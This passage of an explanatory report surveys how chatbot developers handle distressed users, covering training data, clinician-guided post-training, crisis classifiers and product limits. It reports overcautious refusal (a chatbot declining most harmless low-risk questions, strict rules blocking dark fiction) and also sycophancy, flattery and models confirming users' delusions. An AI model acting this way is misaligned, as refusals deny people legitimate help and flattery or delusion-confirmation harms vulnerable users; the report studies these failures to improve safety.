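Filters can also remove the wrong text. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* found that the word blocklist used for C4 disproportionately removed text from and about minority groups. A blocklist of words about abuse would delete survivors' accounts but keep a hopeless short story that contained none of those words.

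OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) describes filtering training data for quality and using classifiers to reduce harmful or sensitive material, such as sexual content involving minors. The short description doesn't mention support forums or fiction.

Developers can also add text to a model's training data. Slingshot AI pretrained the model behind Ash, a mental health chatbot it sells, on psychotherapy data with identifying details removed. Its researchers compared Ash with OpenAI's models, but those differ from Ash in many other ways, so the results can't show how much the psychotherapy data helped. Such data is also scarce, and patients may not want a company to have it.

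### Post-training with clinicians

Post-training can teach a model to stay steady when a user writes bleakly. Such training was the main part of OpenAI's October 2025 update, which more than 170 clinicians worked on. The company wrote detailed guides to sensitive conversations that described good and bad replies, and used them to train and evaluate GPT-5.

OpenAI reported that replies falling short of its guides had become 65% to 80% less common. It measured the change in three ways.

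| Area | Fall in poor replies, live traffic (compared with August's GPT-5) | Fall in poor replies, clinicians' ratings (compared with GPT-4o) | Replies that met the guides, automated test (August to October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

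The clinicians' ratings are the most informative, although OpenAI recruited the clinicians. The other two measures show how closely the model follows OpenAI's guides, not whether the guides are right. On the clinicians' ratings, the new model still gave 48 to 61 poor replies for every 100 from GPT-4o. The test cases were deliberately hard, so these figures don't show how often ordinary users get a poor reply. The 65% figure for suicide and self-harm also includes the effect of other safeguards that OpenAI introduced around the same time.

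In its report on GPT-5.1, OpenAI says its hard tests are typically very long conversations that already contain bad replies from older models. This makes them a demanding check on whether a model can recover from earlier mistakes.

Some of the gains haven't lasted. OpenAI also tests its models with simulated users who try to provoke bad replies, and measures the share of replies that comply with its policies. In conversations about self-harm, that share rose from 81.6% for GPT-5.3 Instant to 96.7% for the June 2026 version of GPT-5.5 Instant, then fell to 90.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which replaced that model in August. The failure rate therefore tripled, from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI called the drop in compliance statistically significant but saw no matching increase in failures in trials with live users, and said it would investigate the difference.

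Anthropic trains Claude on human feedback and on data based on the company's idea of Claude's character. Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users* reports the share of appropriate replies in three tests about suicide and self-harm.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Single messages with a clear risk | 97.2% | 98.6% |
| Conversations with several exchanges | 56% | 86% |
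| Continuing real conversations from older Claude models | 36% | 91% |

Tests of single messages alone would have shown almost no difference between these models. Opus 4.5 refused 0.075% of harmless requests on these subjects, such as questions about suicide prevention research, so it doesn't seem to have improved by refusing more often.

Both companies wrote and graded their own tests, but Transluce independently found large improvements across model generations. Activation capping could add another safeguard while a model is running, though the evidence so far that it helps distressed users comes from a few replayed conversations.

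### When ratings reward the wrong reply

Post-training can also make a chatbot worse if it rewards whatever users like. Developers often collect people's choices between pairs of replies and train a reward model to predict them. In the usual formula, the chance that people prefer reply A to reply B depends on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

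Suppose, with invented numbers, that users choose a reply that agrees with them over one that gently questions them 60% of the time. The difference in reward is then ln(60/40), or about 0.41. If training takes full advantage of this difference, the odds of agreement change as follows:

new odds = old odds × e^(difference in reward / β)

β (beta) sets how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. If the model used to agree 30% of the time and β is 0.1, a mild preference among users for agreement raises the odds of agreeing about 58-fold, so the model ends up agreeing 96% of the time.

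OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter users. It later explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had limited flattery. Ratings are a particularly poor way to detect endorsement, because ordinary readers often missed it in Chi and colleagues' experiment.

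Training for a warm tone can have a similar effect even if nobody rewards agreement. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five models to write more warmly, then gave them tasks with known answers (*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, *Nature*, 2026). In the 2025 version of the study, error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. The warmer models were also more likely to agree with users' false beliefs, especially when the user sounded sad. Models trained to be colder didn't lose accuracy in this way, so the extra training alone doesn't explain the errors.

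That result is worrying for distressed users, who are often sad and may believe something false about themselves, such as that their family would be better off without them. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani et al., 2026) cites it as a reason to worry about people with delusions too.

Anthropic describes a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy in its own models. It had the models continue older conversations in which Claude may have been sycophantic, and counted how often they changed course. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 37% of the time and Opus 4.5 did so 10% of the time. Anthropic had trained Haiku to push back more, which testers sometimes found excessive, and had reduced that tendency in Opus. The rates look worse than they are because Anthropic didn't limit the test to conversations that needed correcting.

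A chatbot may be able to avoid confirming delusions without becoming more dismissive of the user's feelings. In Aquilina and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were about equally unlikely to confirm a delusion, but GPT-5.5 was less dismissive. Human raters often disagreed about dismissiveness, so the size of that difference is uncertain.

### Written descriptions of character

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish long documents that describe how their models should behave. Such documents can specify what a model should do when the register of a conversation conflicts with the user's needs.

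In October 2025, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The revision states more explicitly that the model should respect users' relationships with other people, avoid affirming baseless beliefs that may be linked to distress, and pay closer attention to indirect signs of suicide risk. The document also tells the model not to flatter users. It allows some disturbing content in creative work that it rules out elsewhere, but the December 2025 version keeps certain limits for teenagers even when they ask for fiction.

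Anthropic uses *Claude's Constitution* to train Claude and treats it as the final authority on how Claude should behave. The version published in January 2026 compares Claude to a good actor, who can change tone and style to suit a part while keeping the same values. Claude may give emotional support but should care whether the person has other support. Users can ask it to stop suggesting professional help if there are no signs of risk. When a life is in danger, Claude should by default point people to emergency services, regardless of instructions from the company running the product. In fiction, it should weigh the value of the creative work against the harm it might do.

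The actor comparison addresses register most directly, because it allows Claude to write Ruth's despair without taking a despairing tone with the user. OpenAI's text is more specific about delusions and teenagers. Under either document, the model has to judge from context how to respond when an adult asks for the page about Ruth.

The effect of these documents is hard to measure because the companies use them together with other kinds of training. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude doesn't always behave as its constitution describes. Common Sense Media (2026) tested Claude using accounts for users aged 13 to 17 and found that Claude offered crisis resources and held firm when testers pushed back or changed the subject. But it also concluded that Claude couldn't reliably choose between giving information, listening and referring the user elsewhere. That choice depends on context, so it is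 hard to write rules for it in advance.

### Instructions during the conversation

The system prompt is the quickest thing to change, since the model doesn't need retraining. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, it found that some of their replies about suicide and self-harm were worse than those of earlier models. Anthropic says that changes to its claude.ai system prompt largely fixed these problems. Other companies that build products on the same models write their own system prompts, so their users may not get the same protection.

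Instructions are more likely to work if they tell a model what to do as well as what to notice. In Goel and colleagues' experiment, a clinicians' guide improved replies, but labels describing the user's distress did not. A June 2026 study by Aquilina and colleagues tested several kinds of instruction in conversations with and without delusions.

The researchers wrote 30 simulated users based on 40 reported cases in which a chatbot had reinforced someone's delusions. Each user had two equally distressed versions, only one of which held a delusion, such as that the chatbot was conscious or that the user had a divine mission. Conversations lasted 16 turns and moved from casual talk to thoughts of self-harm, suicide or harming others. The distress rose on three schedules, and the schedule had no detectable effect on the average results.

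Some models responded very differently when the user had a delusion. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed the delusion in fewer than 5% of replies, a large Llama model in 41%, and three smaller models in 53% to 61%. During the most dangerous stage, OLMo-3-7B, one of the smaller models, directed users to help in 37% of its replies when they had no delusion, but in only 8% when they had one.

When asked to rate the user's distress, the models rated it about equally high in both versions, so the weaker models could recognise the distress but didn't act on it. Aquilina and colleagues suspect that each time a chatbot accepts part of the delusion, stepping in later becomes harder. Among the conversations with delusions, those with longer runs of acceptance had fewer referrals to help.

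The researchers then tried several ways to improve the four models that had done badly. Most added a step before each reply.

| What the researchers added | Result |
|---|---|
| The model assesses the user's distress | More referrals to help, but less help with harm only when the user had no delusion |
| The model assesses whether the user has a delusion, then writes itself advice on how to reply | Less confirmation of delusions and more referrals |
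| The model writes itself advice without an assessment | No clear change in referrals |
| The model summarises the conversation | Fewer referrals |
| A fixed system prompt about safety | More referrals, but no clear change in confirmation of delusions |

Assessing distress cut the odds that the chatbot would help with harm by 64% for users without delusions, but barely changed them for users with delusions (the odds ratio was 0.36 × 2.69, or about 0.97, where 1 means no change).

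Combining a delusion check with advice worked best, but users with delusions were still less likely to get a referral than users without them. It also adds processing to every reply and depends on a check that some models do badly. One small Llama model wrongly found delusions in 62% of the messages that contained none, and OLMo missed 80% of real delusions. If a chatbot wrongly judges a user to be delusional, it might politely disbelieve their account of an abusive partner.

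The simulated users responded to the chatbot, so the conversations diverged, and part of each result may come from the user being calmer or more agitated. The researchers suggest replaying fixed conversations to separate this effect from the chatbot's own behavior.

Developers could also instruct a model on what to do when it notices itself explaining away a danger. In *DelusionEval*, for example, one model reasoned that it could claim to be alive "within the narrative". Under Anthropic's published system prompt, Claude should refuse a request for content involving children if it finds itself reframing the request to make it acceptable. Applied more widely, a rule that strict would block a lot of legitimate dark fiction, but Claude could ask the user a question at that point instead of refusing.

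### Detecting a crisis

A separate classifier can check the conversation for signs of danger while the main model writes. Because the classifier doesn't have to stay in character, it is less likely to mistake those signs for part of a sad love story. The developer must also decide what should happen when it detects them.

Anthropic's classifier detects suicidal thoughts and fiction about suicide or self-harm. When it finds either, a banner on claude.ai offers human support through ThroughLine, a service with helplines in more than 170 countries. This avoids giving American numbers to people elsewhere, and a novelist can ignore the banner and keep writing. However, the banner doesn't change the main model's reply, so it can't correct a harmful tone.

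OpenAI moves some sensitive conversations to a safer model. This can change the reply itself, but the user may notice that the chatbot's manner suddenly changes just after they confide something.

Google's approach seems to be the most abrupt. According to *AI and Suicide Prevention*, which summarised companies' public policies as of February 2026, if Gemini classifies a message as probably about suicide or self-harm, it redirects the user to crisis resources instead of continuing the conversation. This prevents a harmful reply but may make the person feel dismissed. Gemini evidently doesn't do this every time, since it held conversations of 20 exchanges with simulated suicidal users in Liao and colleagues' tests.

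Classifiers can also miss signs of danger that are spread over several days. A user might say on Monday that they lost their job, then ask about tall bridges in a new conversation on Wednesday. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs that ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses only when there is a serious concern.

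In OpenAI's tests across several conversations, the rate of safe replies about suicide and self-harm rose by 39% with GPT-5.5 Instant. Within single long conversations, OpenAI's updates raised the rate by 50%. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. Users showed no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without the notes.

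Aquilina and colleagues found that summaries made models less likely to refer users to help, perhaps because the summaries repeated the delusion. OpenAI's notes may avoid this problem because they are narrower and meant to be factual. But they scored lower for accuracy (4.34 out of 5) than for relevance (4.93), and a mistaken note could make ChatGPT treat a harmless question as a sign of risk.

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) is the largest published check of a classifier in real use. Four of its six researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes and sells Ash, the chatbot studied. Ash has a fast classifier that flags possible risk and a slower language model that checks the flags. If the language model confirms a risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources and monitors Ash's replies more closely for up to five turns.

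The researchers examined 20,000 conversations with users who had agreed to share them. They found no case in which a user at risk of suicide failed to receive crisis resources, and three in which someone mentioned self-harm and received none. But clinicians reviewed only conversations that an LLM judge had flagged and the classifier had missed, so they wouldn't have seen any that both had missed. The result also shows only that a resource appeared, which is weak evidence about the quality of the rest of the conversation.

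The same study compares Ash with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 on 30 questions about suicide, which clinicians had rated for risk. Ash answered 11% of them directly, against 54% to 68% for the OpenAI models. The study's summary presents this as less harmful content, but part of the difference came from Ash not answering harmless questions. It answered only 5% of the very low-risk questions, while the OpenAI models answered all of them. On the very high-risk questions, Ash, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 all gave direct answers less than 1% of the time. Ash was more careful than the OpenAI models with questions between these extremes.

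Companies that sell products in this field have useful data that outsiders lack, and these researchers published enough detail for readers to notice the problem. VERA-MH and mPACT also come largely from such companies, so their definitions of a safe reply deserve the same scrutiny.

### Limits on the product

The companies can also limit who uses a chatbot and for how long, and alert other people when a user is in crisis. ChatGPT suggests breaks during long sessions, and Anthropic requires Claude users to be at least 18. OpenAI trains ChatGPT not to engage in romantic role-play with users it believes are under 18, or to present itself to them as a substitute for real relationships.

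OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol met the company's standards for teenagers in 98.7% of hard cases about self-harm and 80.8% of those about eating disorders. The previous model scored 63.5% on eating disorders, but OpenAI found no statistically significant differences overall. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media still judged the product an unacceptable risk in October 2026, after finding failures in five areas.

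Protection for teenagers is also supposed to include alerts to parents, not just safe replies. Chakarian (2026), in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, reported a failure of these alerts. Tests of the chatbot's replies would not reveal this failure, because the model can write a careful answer even when no alert goes out.

Adults have a similar problem with ChatGPT's trusted contact feature. Someone in crisis may find it difficult to set up, according to *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* (Chatterjee, 2026). ChatGPT could offer the feature to everyone at sign-up, when most people are calm enough to choose a contact.

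Alerts that depend on human review also need enough reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that couldn't keep up with the disturbing messages. Automatic alerts would be faster but would produce more false alarms, which could expose a teenager's private thoughts to a parent for no reason.

Even a correct alert can do harm if the teenager is afraid of the parent who receives it. Letting teenagers name another adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, would reduce that danger, but a parent who controls the account might object to the person chosen or never let the teenager choose.
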